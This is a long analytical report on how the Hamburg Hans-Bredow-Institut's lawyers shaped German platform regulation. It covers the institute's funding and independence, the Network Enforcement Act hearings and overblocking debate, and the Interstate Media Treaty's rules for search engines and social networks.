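# The Hans-Bredow-Institut's influence on German platform and AI law

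## The institute, its funding and its routes to lawmakers

The Leibniz Institute for Media Research | Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI) is a non-profit foundation in Hamburg that studies media, their use and the law that governs them. Its lawyers advise German and European lawmakers on rules for broadcasters, search engines, social networks and, more recently, artificial intelligence. According to its *Organisation, Financing and History*, the broadcaster Nordwestdeutscher Rundfunk (NWDR) and the University of Hamburg founded the institute on 30 May 1950. They named it after Hans Bredow, the broadcasting commissioner of the Weimar Republic.

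Since 1979 HBI has combined legal research on regulation with empirical research on communication. Wolfgang Hoffmann-Riem, the law professor who headed it from that year until 1995, later became a judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. In January 2019 the institute joined the Leibniz Association, a group of non-university research institutes funded jointly by the federal government and the 16 German states (Länder). It is still small, with 45 researchers at the end of 2022, 14 of whom had law degrees, according to the German Science Council's *Stellungnahme zum Antrag auf strategische Erweiterung des Leibniz-Instituts für Medienforschung* (2024). The council (Wissenschaftsrat) advises the federal government and the Länder on research policy.

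Four lawyers appear repeatedly in the disputes over platform and AI law. Wolfgang Schulz has sat on HBI's board of directors since 2001 and now chairs it. He is also a professor of media law at the University of Hamburg. His HIIG profile, *Wolfgang Schulz, Prof. Dr*, lists posts close to lawmaking. He served on a commission of inquiry of the Bundestag, the federal parliament, on the internet and digital society from 2010 to 2013, and he chaired a Council of Europe expert committee on internet intermediaries in 2016 and 2017. Matthias Kettemann works on internet law and has often published with Schulz. Stephan Dreyer has written reports with Schulz on disinformation and on automated decisions. Tobias Mast wrote an opinion in the more recent disputes over platform law.

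### Who makes the rules

Three levels of government share the power to regulate online communication in Germany. The federation legislates on criminal law and most economic matters. In 2017 it passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), which required large social networks to handle complaints about criminal content within set deadlines. Much of the argument over the act concerned overblocking, in which platforms remove lawful content to avoid penalties.

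The Länder are responsible for broadcasting and media diversity. They legislate jointly through treaties that their parliaments approve. The current treaty is the Interstate Media Treaty (MStV) of 2020. It covers "media intermediaries", its term for services such as search engines and social networks that gather and rank other people's journalistic content. The state media authorities (Landesmedienanstalten), which regulate private broadcasting and online media, enforce the treaty. These authorities are separate from the ministries because, under the constitutional principle of independence from the state (Staatsferne), government must not control public communication.

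The European Union now makes much of the remaining law. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) applies directly to online intermediaries in every member state, and the German Digital Services Act of 2024 (DDG) mainly names the authorities that enforce it in Germany. An adviser who wants to change a rule therefore has to reach the body responsible for it, which may be a Bundestag committee, the state governments that negotiate the treaty, or the EU institutions in Brussels.

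Regulated self-regulation, also called co-regulation, connects HBI to all three levels. Under this model, an industry body applies the rules while a public authority recognises and supervises that body. HBI told the Wissenschaftsrat that the concept rests in part on the institute's own work. This is HBI's description of itself, and it does not show whether a given law took the model from HBI.

### Three routes to lawmakers

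HBI researchers took part in the Bundestag's expert hearings on the NetzDG in 2017 and 2019. In such hearings, a parliamentary committee publicly questions invited experts on a bill. The parliamentary groups choose the experts, so an invitation shows that at least one group expected something useful from the witness, but not that the committee agreed with the testimony.

A commissioned report (Gutachten) is a study or legal opinion that a ministry, authority or commission orders and pays for. HBI produced one on media convergence for the Länder in 2014. In November 2021, Dreyer, Schulz and two colleagues delivered another, ordered by the media authority of North Rhine-Westphalia, on the risks of disinformation, gaps in regulation and suitable countermeasures. HIIG records that Schulz gave a talk under the same title nine days after the date on the report, at an online event that the state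 media authorities held for a Brussels audience. Because the client was a regulator, it had an interest in what the report concluded about gaps in regulation.

HBI researchers can also comment publicly without being invited to. In 2017, Schulz published four pages of comments on the draft NetzDG on HBI's website. In May 2025, Kettemann spoke at a briefing for journalists held by the Science Media Center, which supplies the press with scientists' assessments. In 2026, the two wrote an article in the newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung* headlined "Das ist keine Zensur!" (That is not censorship!). Public comments show what HBI researchers wanted more clearly than the other routes do, but they also leave the least evidence of who listened.

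The federation and the Länder fund HBI, which told the Wissenschaftsrat that it stands ready to give them reports, background talks, appearances at hearings and comments on bills. It said these services take up about 5% of its researchers' working time, and services to others and the public a further 15%. The background talks leave no public text to compare with a later law.

### What the evaluators found

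The fullest outside judgement dates from January 2018, when HBI was applying to join the Leibniz Association. In the Wissenschaftsrat's *Stellungnahme zum Antrag auf Aufnahme der Stiftung Hans-Bredow-Institut für Medienforschung* (2018), the council rated the institute "very good" overall. It gave the same grade for scientific quality and for structural relevance to the research system, and "excellent" for significance beyond the region. (The Hans-Bredow-Institut (2018) swapped the last two grades in its own press release.)

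The council called HBI's specific expertise in advising on media law and policy unique in Germany and noted demand for it at national and European level. In 2007 it had found a structural gap in the media policy advice available to politicians and the public. It now thought that HBI filling this gap alone was neither likely nor desirable, and wanted several cooperating centres with different specialities. It also asked that the scientific advisory board, which audits the institute's work, draw members from a wider range of countries and disciplines and include people less closely connected to HBI.

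HBI's current board has seven members, none of them from Hamburg, but two teach at the University of Zurich, one of the two universities at the centre of HBI's European cooperation. The board therefore looks reasonably, though not entirely, distant from the institute.

On 26 November 2024, the Senate of the Leibniz Association recommended that the federation and the Länder continue their joint funding of the Hans-Bredow-Institut (HBI). The institute's *Funding for the HBI Continues* gives the year as 2020 in its opening paragraph and 2024 in its last. The evaluators did not visit Hamburg until March 2024, and the Leibniz-Gemeinschaft's press release, *Leibniz-Einrichtungen in München, Mannheim, Bremerhaven, Dortmund und Hamburg evaluiert* (2024), gives the later date. The Senate described HBI as a sought-after adviser to broadcasters and politicians. The next review is due after the normal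 seven years.

These judgements concern the quality of HBI's advice and the demand for it; neither body tried to trace specific statutory provisions to the institute. In July 2024 the Wissenschaftsrat recommended that HBI develop indicators and instruments to measure whether its knowledge transfer works. It also called greater international visibility in regulatory research "urgently" necessary, because the field now centres on EU laws such as the DSA and the AI Act. HBI conceded that it could not contribute continuously to European legislation without a larger budget. Its influence is therefore probably weaker in Brussels than in Berlin or the state capitals.

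### Who pays

In 2016 HBI had a budgeted income of €2.7 million. Hamburg gave €1.5 million of it, and public broadcasters and their advertising companies gave about €0.5 million, close to a fifth. Most of the rest was earmarked income. Since HBI joined the Leibniz Association, the federal government and the states have each paid half of its core grant, with Hamburg paying three quarters of the states' half.

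In 2023 HBI received a core grant of about €2.05 million and other income of about €3.65 million, of which €2.25 million came from project grants and research contracts. The Wissenschaftsrat's key figures for that year do not list the broadcasters' contributions separately. HBI has applied for an expansion that would add €1.48 million in 2026 and €3.34 million a year by 2029. The latter amount exceeds the entire 2023 core grant. The Wissenschaftsrat rated the plan "excellent".

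Third-party funds, the money that HBI wins for particular projects, have grown faster than the core grant:

| Source of third-party funds | 2014–2016 (€2.0 million) | 2020–2023 (€9.02 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Federation and Länder | 19% | 32.4% |
| European Union | 19% | 21.1% |
| German Research Foundation (DFG) | 3.2% | 20.3% |
| Business | 12% | 7.1% |
| Leibniz Association | – | 5.2% |
| Foundations and others | 46% | 14.0% |

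The share from business fell, but the amount roughly doubled, from about €80,000 a year (12% of €2.0 million over three years) to about €160,000 a year (7.1% of €9.02 million over four years). Business money is still a small part of HBI's income. The larger change is the rise in funding from the DFG, which awards grants through peer review and has no stake in media law.

### Doubts about independence

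Public broadcasters and the state media authorities both help fund HBI, and both have a direct interest in media law. The broadcasters helped to found the institute and have paid towards it for decades. The authorities became funders after Germany allowed private broadcasting. Broadcasters gain if search engines and social networks must treat journalistic content fairly, and the authorities gain powers if they supervise that duty.

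The same bodies help to oversee HBI through its board of trustees, which decides on the budget and appoints the directors. Seven of the board's nine members come from bodies that make media law, apply it or are subject to it: four from federal or Hamburg ministries and offices, one each from the broadcasters NDR and ZDF, and one from the media authority for Hamburg and Schleswig-Holstein. The other two come from the University of Hamburg and Reporters Without Borders.

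HBI calls itself independent, but it told the Wissenschaftsrat that until a few years before 2017 it had been under heavy pressure to win outside projects and commissions to cover its core budget, which had made it harder to develop its own research profile. Larger grants from Hamburg between 2012 and 2015 eased the pressure. They made the institute less dependent on clients but more dependent on a government. In 2018 the Wissenschaftsrat thought a third-party share of 28% appropriate. In 2024 it found the share rather high, at about the size of the core budget, but its concern was that staff were overloaded and basic research had too little secure money.

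Schulz's second post, as a research director of the Alexander von Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin, raises a more serious doubt. HIIG's *Research Report 2025* (2025) also lists Kettemann among the institute's fellows and associates. Two Berlin universities and a social science centre founded HIIG in 2011, with HBI as an "integrated cooperation partner", in HIIG's words. They did so with a donation pledged by Google, according to HIIG's *Structure and organisation of the institute*.

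Google funded HIIG well beyond its start-up phase. HIIG (2013) announced that the company had extended its basic funding early, with 2014 to 2016 assured and 2017 to 2019 as an option. HIIG (2019) reported a further €4.5 million from GFI gGmbH, a Google subsidiary. HIIG (2025) states that until 2023 it was "primarily funded by Google", and that three foundations have since granted it €4 million. HIIG's *Financing* lists Facebook among former partners, funders and supporters, but it gives no sums and does not separate funders from partners, so the listing is only weak evidence that Facebook funded HIIG.

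Lawmakers settled the NetzDG, the MStV and the DSA while Google, which owns a search engine and the video platform YouTube, was HIIG's main funder. Schulz argued against the NetzDG in 2017 and published a paper on it in HIIG's discussion series in 2018. His position suited Google, which had to comply with the act. This does not show that the money shaped his position, which a lawyer who cares about free speech could reach independently. But readers of his comments had good reason to want to know about his post at HIIG.

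In reply, HIIG points to its rules. Donors give to the institute as a whole, not to specific topics. The research directors, who also belong to academic institutions, set the agenda, and an international advisory board reviews it. HIIG's *Fundraising Governance* (2025) adds that the institute follows guidelines for good scientific practice based on those of the DFG. These rules make it hard for a donor to dictate a result. They do less to limit the influence a donor has through the prospect of renewed funding, since an institute that depends mainly on one company's gifts has a reason not to offend that company, whatever the contract allows.

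Broadcasters and media authorities tend to want firm duties for search engines and social networks, while Google would rather have few. Because these interests conflict, the funding alone doesn't show which way HBI's advice would lean, and any suspicion of bias has to be checked against what its researchers argued in each case.

### A test for influence

A law that matches HBI's advice is weak evidence that HBI shaped it. Civil servants, courts, companies and campaign groups all push on the same bill, often for the same change. Four questions help to tell a proposal that lawmakers adopted from one that can be traced to the institute:

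1. Did HBI propose it, in a dated text?
2. Did the legal text change afterwards, in that direction?
3. Did others ask for the same thing?
4. Did lawmakers name HBI as the source?

If the answer to the first two questions is yes, lawmakers adopted something HBI had asked for. If others had asked for it too, HBI may have strengthened the case, but nobody can say by how much. The fourth question can settle the matter, because the official explanation of a German bill or the committee report on changes to it may cite an expert or a study. Often neither does, so the test will miss some real influence, especially influence through background talks. A result of "not traceable" means that the public documents are not enough to decide the case.

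## The dispute over the Network Enforcement Act

In May 2017, four months before a federal election, the governing Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and Social Democrats (SPD) introduced a bill in the Bundestag that became the NetzDG. The bill covered commercial social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany.

As passed, the Act obliged these networks to remove or block "manifestly unlawful" content within 24 hours of a complaint, and other unlawful content generally within seven days. Content was unlawful if it fell under one of about twenty listed criminal offences, including incitement to hatred, threats and insult. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year had to publish a report on those complaints every six months. A company could be fined up to €50 million, but only for systematic failures in handling complaints.

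### The government's case

The Justice Ministry argued that the bill made nothing illegal that had been legal before. German law already required networks to remove criminal content they knew about, and the bill would make them do so quickly and reliably. The ministry called unchecked hate crime a massive danger to peaceful coexistence in a free, open and democratic society. It had first asked the companies to improve their complaints systems voluntarily, but in 2017 it said it was dissatisfied with the results.

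Its main evidence was a test by jugendschutz.net, a monitoring centre for the protection of minors. A lawyer from the centre described the test to the Bundestag's legal affairs committee at the expert hearing of 19 June 2017 (Bundestag, *Wortprotokoll der 153. Sitzung*, 2017). Early that year, the centre posed as ordinary users and reported 540 posts that it judged to be incitement or banned symbols. YouTube removed 90% of them, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. After the centre reported the remaining posts again under its own name, the totals rose to 100% for YouTube and Twitter and 93% for Facebook.

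This is fairly good evidence that the networks could recognise such content and were neglecting ordinary users' complaints. It is not evidence about overblocking, because the centre had chosen only posts it considered illegal. The justice minister, Heiko Maas, had told the Bundestag that overblocking could not really happen, since the fines punished only systemic faults.

### What Schulz argued

Schulz, one of ten experts at the hearing, began by conceding to the committee that it was not enough to say that criminal law applies online too. Posts spread fast, there are very many of them, and it is often unclear who wrote them.

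Schulz thought the drafters had underestimated the bill's effects. It would give networks a reason to remove lawful posts and to use software that could not yet reliably recognise irony or critical quotation. Supporters presented the bill as mere enforcement of existing rights, but it also made a basic decision about who bears responsibility for content online, which Schulz wanted lawmakers to consider in a wider setting. He also objected to the choice of the Federal Office of Justice as supervisor. The office, which would impose the fines, is subordinate to the Justice Ministry, and he asked how this fitted with independence from the state. He accepted that it would deal with systemic failures and not single posts, but it would still be a government body acting on public communication.

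His main request was for regulated self-regulation, written into the Act itself. He pointed to German youth-protection law, where industry bodies already worked in this way, and said the model kept the state at a distance and intruded less on free speech. He also asked for:

- a remedy for users whose lawful posts a network had removed
- a review of whether every listed offence justified such an intrusion
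- regard for legal justifications, so that a post would not count as unlawful merely because it matched the outward description of an offence
- an evaluation of the Act's effects on fundamental and human rights

Schulz was more cautious than the bill's fiercest critics, such as Reporters Without Borders, which wanted the Bundestag to reject the whole bill. He said self-regulation was no cure-all, but HBI had studied such systems, partly across Europe, and concluded that they could be very effective if lawmakers built them properly. He doubted that it made sense to build one in a hurry, when the Bundestag had only two sitting weeks left. When Renate Künast, the Green politician who chaired the hearing, asked whether networks could judge posts this fast at all, Schulz compared the task to the "right to be forgotten", under which search engines already weigh privacy against free communication.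 He said it could work, but only under demanding conditions.

### Those who disagreed

Ulf Bornemann, a Hamburg public prosecutor who spoke for the German Association of Judges, backed the bill without reservation. His office had opened 40 hate-crime investigations in 2014 and 262 in 2016. It usually needed account data from a foreign company to identify a suspect, and formal requests for legal assistance took months. The United States helped only where a post also announced imminent violence, so many cases of Holocaust denial went unpunished.

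In his evidence, Bornemann mainly supported the bill's duty to name a contact in Germany for courts and prosecutors. Schulz had not attacked this duty. On the offences, Bornemann's view was close to that of the critics. He opposed two additions proposed by the Bundesrat, the chamber of the Länder governments, because even prosecutors needed weeks to investigate such cases. He preferred offences that a reader could recognise from the post alone.

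Rolf Schwartmann, a media lawyer from Cologne, answered Schulz more directly. In his view, the bill regulated only a complaints procedure: how many people check a post, what training they have, and how long they may take. An authority supervising this procedure would not be judging opinions, so he saw little conflict with independence from the state. He still considered the draft unconstitutional, because rigid deadlines combined with high fines would push companies to delete in every doubtful case. He proposed adding the words "as a rule" to the deadlines and protecting companies from fines if they followed the standards of a recognised self-regulation body.

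Schwartmann's distinction between procedure and content is hard to maintain in practice. Ulf Buermeyer, a Berlin judge, pointed out at the same hearing that an authority can hardly tell whether a complaints system works without looking at how many of its decisions are wrong, which requires judging the posts themselves. The drafters had foreseen this difficulty and required the Federal Office to ask the local court in Bonn to rule on particular posts before imposing a fine based on their illegality. This answered part of Schulz's objection, but Buermeyer thought it would overwhelm the court and that the office would never manage to issue a fine.

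Bernd Holznagel, a media lawyer from Münster, took a middle position. He welcomed the idea of treating hate speech as a compliance problem, much as financial law treats misconduct in banks. But he predicted that the Federal Constitutional Court would strike the bill down unless lawmakers amended it, because it rewarded networks for deleting posts rather than examining them. Schulz explicitly endorsed these constitutional concerns.

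### What lawmakers changed

The Bundestag passed the Act on 30 June 2017, eleven days after the hearing, and amended it substantially in 2021. The table compares Schulz's requests with both versions.

| Schulz's request | Others at the hearing who wanted it | Act of 2017 | Reform of 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated self-regulation | Schwartmann, Holznagel, two industry bodies | Optional, for difficult cases | Kept |
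| Remedy for wrongly removed posts | Schwartmann, Holznagel, several members of parliament | None | Networks must review a removal if the user objects |
| Shorter list of offences | Holznagel | Three offences out, one in | No cut |
| Regard for legal justifications | Reporters Without Borders | Added to the definition of unlawful content | Kept |
| Evaluation | No other expert in the oral session | No clause, but the ministry commissioned one | – |
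| Supervisor independent of government | No other expert in the oral session | Federal Office of Justice | Same office, with wider powers |

The Act added self-regulation, which had not been in the bill. A network could now pass a difficult case to a recognised industry body and accept its decision. This addition may not have been HBI's doing, because the Bundesrat, the digital industry association Bitkom and FSM, the self-regulation body for online media, had all recommended co-regulation before Schulz spoke. Elisabeth Winkelmeier-Becker, a CDU/CSU member, said during the questions that such a system was increasingly emerging as a possible way forward. Holznagel traced the Bundesrat's idea of a clearing house to Hamburg, one of HBI's funders. HBI could have contributed quietly, but the transcript contains no evidence that it did.

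Schulz did not claim the Act as a victory. *Probleme und Potenziale des NetzDG* (Schulz, Kettemann and Heldt 2019), an HBI working paper, collects five of the institute's texts on the Act. One of them, which Schulz first published in 2018, explains how the Act differs from youth-protection law. Under youth-protection law, the industry body takes over monitoring and sanctions, and the state authority has a reduced role. In the NetzDG, lawmakers "did not build on" that model. They adopted the notion of self-regulation but left the Federal Office in charge. By May 2018 no company had used the self-regulation option. FSM applied for recognition that December and obtained it only in January 2020.

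Other changes were closer to what other witnesses had proposed. Lawmakers qualified the seven-day limit with the words "as a rule", as Schwartmann had proposed. They also removed disparagement of the federal president, of the state and its symbols, and of constitutional bodies from the Act's list of offences. Holznagel had asked for this, arguing that the state needs no special protection in public debate, while Schulz had only questioned the list in general terms. At the same time, lawmakers added the violation of intimate privacy through images to the list.

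Schulz made two requests that no other expert made in the oral session, and these would be the easiest to trace to him. Lawmakers rejected the one about the supervisor. The ministry did commission an evaluation, but governments often review new laws, so it might have done so without his request.

### Kettemann in 2019

HBI had a second chance to advise the same committee in May 2019, when Kettemann represented the institute at an expert hearing on four opposition proposals. They ranged from full repeal, which the far-right AfD wanted, to a Green motion to develop the Act and strengthen users' rights.

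Kettemann (2019), in *Stellungnahme als Sachverständiger für die öffentliche Anhörung zum Netzwerkdurchsetzungsgesetz*, took a milder tone than Schulz had. The Act was now in force, and he treated it as something to improve. He credited it with making the debate about online speech more public. In his account, networks had expanded their moderation of German-language content disproportionately, partly because of the Act, and the public knew far more about their filtering than before. But nobody could say whether the Act had improved law enforcement, its actual purpose, because the data was lacking.

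He gave up little in substance. He called for a shorter list of offences, without those that authorities prosecute only at the victim's request, and for an easy way to have wrongly deleted posts restored. He considered the Federal Office unsuitable as a supervisor because the Act did not rule out ministerial interference in its decisions on particular networks. He also complained that, as far as anyone knew, the government had never assessed the Act's impact on human rights.

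Much of his statement assessed the Act against a Council of Europe recommendation of March 2018, which Germany had supported. It warns states against complaint procedures that encourage the removal of legal content, "for example due to inappropriately short timeframes". Schulz had chaired the expert committee that prepared the recommendation. In 2017 he had told the Bundestag about the committee's work on users' right to object, and by 2019 HBI could present its position as an agreed European standard. The standard carries weight because governments adopted it, but it is not a wholly independent confirmation of Schulz's argument.

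The 2021 reform gave users the review procedure that both men had wanted. By then, members of almost every parliamentary group had asked about such a procedure or demanded one, so the reform matches HBI's advice but cannot be traced to it.

### Did networks remove too much?

The networks' own reports provided the first chance to test Schulz's prediction of overblocking. Amélie Heldt, a junior researcher at HBI, analysed the first reports, which covered January to June 2018, in *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (2019). Twitter received about 265,000 complaints and acted on 11% of them. YouTube received about 215,000 and acted on 27%. Facebook counted only 1,704 reported posts and removed 21%.

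The figures for the second half of 2018 were similar. Kettemann gives 256,462 complaints for Twitter and about 250,000 for YouTube. Facebook had 1,048 reported posts and removed roughly 35% of them.

Facebook's complaint form under the Act was separate from its normal reporting button and, as Heldt noted, harder to find, so most users complained through the normal route and their complaints were not counted. The roughly hundredfold gap between Facebook's count and Twitter's therefore does not measure the difference in illegal content on the two platforms. In July 2019 the Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for an incomplete report.

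These figures are only weak evidence against mass deletion, even though networks rejected most complaints. A network can reject 80% of complaints and still delete many lawful posts among the other 20%. It can also delete posts under its own community standards, which forbid much that the law allows, and both Heldt and Kettemann found that networks preferred to do so. The Act could therefore have led networks to tighten those standards, and the resulting deletions would fall outside the statutory reports.

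Two later evaluations disagreed about whether the Act had led to overblocking. Martin Eifert, a law professor in Berlin, examined the Act for the Justice Ministry in 2020. He judged that complaints handling had improved and found no evidence of overblocking on a notable scale. In 2021, Marc Liesching, a media lawyer in Leipzig, and his colleagues found that the large networks almost always deleted content under their own standards rather than the Act, and they took this as a sign of overblocking.

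Both studies describe networks that apply their own rules first and the Act second, but they differ over whether the Act made those rules stricter. This is hard to establish because the networks were also under pressure from advertisers, the European Commission and other governments in the same years. A proper test would need lawyers to judge each post in a random sample of those removed before and after the Act. Neither study seems to have had such a sample, so Schulz's prediction is unproven. The strongest version of it, in which networks delete nearly everything that anyone reports, looks wrong.

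### The objection from EU law

A second criticism, based on the country-of-origin principle in the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000, has been much more successful. Under this principle, only the member state where an online service is established may regulate it in the areas the directive covers. Facebook, Google and Twitter were established in Ireland.

Schulz argued in his 2018 paper, reprinted by Schulz and colleagues, that the NetzDG probably broke this rule. The directive lets other states step in to fight crime, but he read that exception as covering only individual cases. He thought a general law for all large networks would let Germany claim jurisdiction "through the back door". He also thought the fixed deadlines went too far, because the directive requires hosts to act "expeditiously" and different time limits in each country would defeat its aim of common rules.

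FSM's representative had raised the objection before HBI did, at the 2017 hearing, where Schulz did not mention it in his oral remarks. Buermeyer had disagreed with it, at least for the duty to name a German contact. He read the exception for crime-fighting more broadly and expected no resistance from the European Commission.

The courts adopted the narrow reading. In March 2022 the Cologne administrative court ruled in interim proceedings that Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, did not for the time being have to follow a duty, added in 2021, to pass suspected criminal content and user data to the Federal Criminal Police Office. It held that this duty violated the country-of-origin principle. In Meta's case it also objected to the Federal Office of Justice supervising video-sharing services, because EU media law requires an independent authority and the office is not independent.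 Schulz had made much the same complaint in 2017, but based it on the German principle of independence from the state.

On 9 November 2023 the EU Court of Justice ruled in case C-376/22 that a member state may not impose general and abstract duties on a whole category of online services established elsewhere in the EU. Schulz had defended this reading of EU law five years earlier. Google, Meta and TikTok had brought the case against a similar Austrian law, and the Cologne rulings concerned only the additions of 2021, so no court ever struck down the German act's 24-hour and seven-day limits. But the EU court's reasoning closely fits those limits, and Germany would have had great difficulty defending them against companies based in Ireland.

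The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) replaced national rules such as the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG), and in May 2024 Germany's Digitale-Dienste-Gesetz (DDG) repealed almost all of the NetzDG. Essentially only the duty to name an agent in Germany who can receive legal documents remains. Bornemann and Buermeyer had both described this duty in 2017 as the central provision of the bill.

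## The dispute over search engines and social networks in state media law

The NetzDG dealt with posts that social networks had to remove, while the Länder took up how search engines and social networks rank the lawful content that remains. German media law has long treated television as a possible danger to free debate, because an owner with a large enough audience could dominate public opinion. The constitution obliges the Länder to prevent such dominance wherever it arises. A search engine affects whether people find the opinions of others, even though it publishes none of its own. The Länder had to decide whether this influence justified duties like those of broadcasters, and how much evidence of harm they needed before imposing them.

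### The 2014 convergence report

In 2014 the Broadcasting Commission, through which the Länder governments prepare joint media law, ordered a report on convergence, the merging of once-separate media and technologies. Schulz wrote it with Winfried Kluth, a professor of public law in Halle, and was mainly responsible for every part not marked as Kluth's. Those parts appear to include the chapters on intermediaries.

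Kluth and Schulz (2014), in *Konvergenz und regulatorische Folgen*, found good evidence that intermediaries mattered. Search engines could reach a 90% share of use, and social networks held on to users through profiles and contacts, which made it hard for rivals to enter the market. In 2012 HBI had asked about 1,000 people aged 14 and over an open-ended question about which sources mattered most for their political opinions. They named the public television news programme *Tagesschau* most often, then Google's search engine, then the tabloid *Bild*.

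The evidence of misuse was much weaker. A company has an obvious economic reason to rank its own services first, and the European Commission was already investigating Google over this. But a search engine for the general public gains little from favouring a political party, though it technically could. Kluth and Schulz called abuse conceivable but not evident. They also said that nobody had yet shown empirically that intermediaries narrow what people read.

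Kluth and Schulz therefore recommended modest steps. The Länder should continuously monitor intermediaries, recording companies' content policies and any politically motivated interference, and the state should fund research. Companies should disclose the "maxims" of their algorithms, meaning the instructions programmers receive about what an algorithm should achieve. Kluth and Schulz opposed disclosing the algorithms themselves, because they are trade secrets and website owners could exploit them to manipulate the rankings.

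A company could instead declare that it had not programmed its service to pursue political, religious or ideological aims. If it then secretly favoured a party, it would break its own declaration. Kluth and Schulz thought a law against abuse could build on such declarations, but they advised against passing one at that time. The risk was unproven, and they doubted that lawmakers could find wording that courts would uphold. They also saw no good case for extending the limits on broadcasters' power over opinion to intermediaries.

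### From the report to a draft treaty

On 11 December 2014, about two months after the date on the report, the chancellor and the heads of the Länder governments agreed to set up a joint commission on media convergence. The *Schlussbericht 2013 2015* of die medienanstalten, the state media authorities' joint organisation, also places the commission after the report. This sequence is weak evidence of influence, because the Länder already intended to hold talks with the federal government and had ordered the report to prepare for them.

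The federal government's commissioner for culture and media and the city of Hamburg co-chaired the working group on intermediaries of the Bund-Länder-Kommission zur Medienkonvergenz. In its final report (2016), the commission agreed that users should be able to tell whether a service ranks content by relevance alone or favours its own products. It also agreed that companies should disclose any unequal treatment on political, religious or ideological grounds.

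This is close to the 2014 proposal, including its three grounds, and is the best sign that HBI's work influenced the later treaty, though it is not proof. Kluth and Schulz noted that calls for transparency were common, and the commission did not name their report when it summarised its results. HBI has since said that the report was part of the basis for the commission's discussions, which is plausible given who ordered it.

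The Länder went against the report on a second point by announcing a ban on discrimination by certain intermediaries, which they included in the draft treaty they published for consultation in 2018. The draft defined discrimination as a deliberate departure from the ranking rules that a company had to publish. This closely resembles the abuse law that Kluth and Schulz had sketched and advised against, and the drafters may have taken it from their report.

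### Evidence of power over opinion

While the governments negotiated, die medienanstalten, the media authorities' joint organisation, published data on the media's influence on opinion. *MedienVielfaltsMonitor I/2017* (2017) shows the internet's weight in forming opinion rising from 17.9% in 2013 to 25.7% in 2017, while television's fell from 36.9% to 33.0%. These figures cover all online media, so they do not show how much of the increase came from intermediaries. In *Gleichgesinnt und überwiegend frustriert?* (2017), the authorities also called social networks agenda-setters for young people.

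HBI contributed a qualitative study, which its researchers presented in Berlin in November 2016 and the authorities put on their website. *Wie fließen Intermediäre in die Meinungsbildung ein?* (Hasebrink, Schmidt and Merten 2016) examined how people use search engines, social networks, photo and video platforms and messaging services when they form opinions, and what users know about algorithmic selection and how the companies earn money. Schmidt, Merten and colleagues (2017) took up the same subject in an HBI working paper, *Zur Relevanz von Online-Intermediären für die Meinungsbildung*.

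Qualitative research can show how a search engine fits into someone's habits, but neither it nor the authorities' percentages can measure how far a change in ranking would shift opinion across a population. An experiment that varied the ranking and then compared people's views would be much better evidence. The Länder legislated without strong evidence of this kind, and the dispute was largely about whether they should legislate without it.

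### HBI's comments on the drafts

Schulz and Dreyer (2018) commented on the first draft of the Medienstaatsvertrag that September in *Stellungnahme zum Diskussionsentwurf eines Medienstaatsvertrags der Länder*. The title of the Hans-Bredow-Institut's *Courageous Step, Further Discussions Necessary* sums up their view. They considered reform necessary and thought the Länder had a duty to examine new services. But they urged lawmakers to proceed carefully, because legal scholars did not yet fully understand what these services do for public debate, and they cited studies that cast doubt on filter bubbles and echo chambers.

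Schulz and Dreyer's first specific objection was to the draft's definitions. The draft had separate rules for "media platforms" and media intermediaries. Media platforms, such as cable networks and video services, combine programmes into an "overall offering", while media intermediaries select and present content without combining it in this way. The draft did not define "overall offering", so a company could not easily tell which rules applied to it. They also thought "media intermediary" covered services too different from each other for one set of rules.

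Schulz and Dreyer also questioned the draft's exemption for intermediaries with fewer than one million users a month in Germany. They asked why a service devoted to one political viewpoint, with just under a million users, should have less influence on opinion than a general search engine with just over a million. They suggested looking at market share instead.

They supported transparency about ranking in principle, but expected companies to struggle to state the exact weight of each criterion, which might also be a legitimate secret. Most of their criticism went to the ban on discrimination. They argued that:

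- users want a search engine or social network to treat content unequally, because they expect results that suit their own needs
- a rule that helps journalism pushes other content down, so that a search for Oman might show news reports where specialist travel agents used to appear
- an official can check objectively whether a cable network carries a channel, but can judge a ranking only by assuming that he knows the right one

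The last objection is the most serious because it concerns independence from the state. Schulz and Dreyer feared that a future government could use the ban to regulate the media according to political conviction. The Oman example is weaker because it is an argument against a duty to display journalism, while the draft's definition of discrimination left companies largely free to choose their own criteria, as long as they published and followed them.

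The Länder published a second draft in July 2019. HBI replied in August with *Schriftliche Stellungnahme zum zweiten Diskussionsentwurf eines Medienstaatsvertrags der Länder vom Juli 2019* (Hölig, Hasebrink and colleagues, 2019), signed by Dreyer and Schulz. HBI acknowledged that the Länder had corrected most of the faulty definitions but said that the overlap between platforms and intermediaries had become worse. The rules for intermediaries had not materially changed, so HBI repeated its objections almost word for word. It also complained that the Länder had given no reasons for keeping what critics had attacked.

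HBI also criticised the findability rules, which would require smart televisions and similar interfaces to display certain broadcasters' content prominently in their menus. It argued that a voice assistant might have to read out the names of all privileged broadcasters before playing the news, and that favoured media apps would displace games and office software in app stores. This criticism went against the interests of some of the institute's own funders, because broadcasters stood to gain from the privileges, while its criticism of the discrimination ban suited Google.

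HBI wanted the Länder to go further in one area, media concentration law, which still centred on television. Schulz and Dreyer found it inconsistent to regulate intermediaries because of their influence but leave them out of concentration law. In 2014 Schulz and Kluth had thought that intermediaries' influence differed too much from that of publishers and broadcasters for them to be included. The later argument does not flatly contradict the earlier one, because it depends on the Länder's own premise that intermediaries are powerful, but the emphasis had clearly changed.

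### What the treaty of 2020 says

The MStV came into force in November 2020. It obliges media intermediaries to publish their main criteria for selecting and presenting content. Intermediaries with particularly high influence over the visibility of journalistic content may not discriminate against it. An intermediary discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria without an objective reason, or if the criteria themselves systematically and unfairly hinder some content. As a rule, only the provider of the affected content can complain, but the media authority may act on its own initiative in obvious cases.

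| HBI's position | MStV of 2020 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency about ranking, but no exact weightings | Companies must publish the main criteria, their weighting and how the algorithms work | Partly adopted |
| Clear and consistent definitions | Many repaired, but "overall offering" still separates platforms from intermediaries | Partly adopted |
| No general ban on discrimination by intermediaries | Ban included | Rejected |
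| No general privileges for selected content on open platforms | User interfaces must make certain broadcasters' content easy to find | Rejected |

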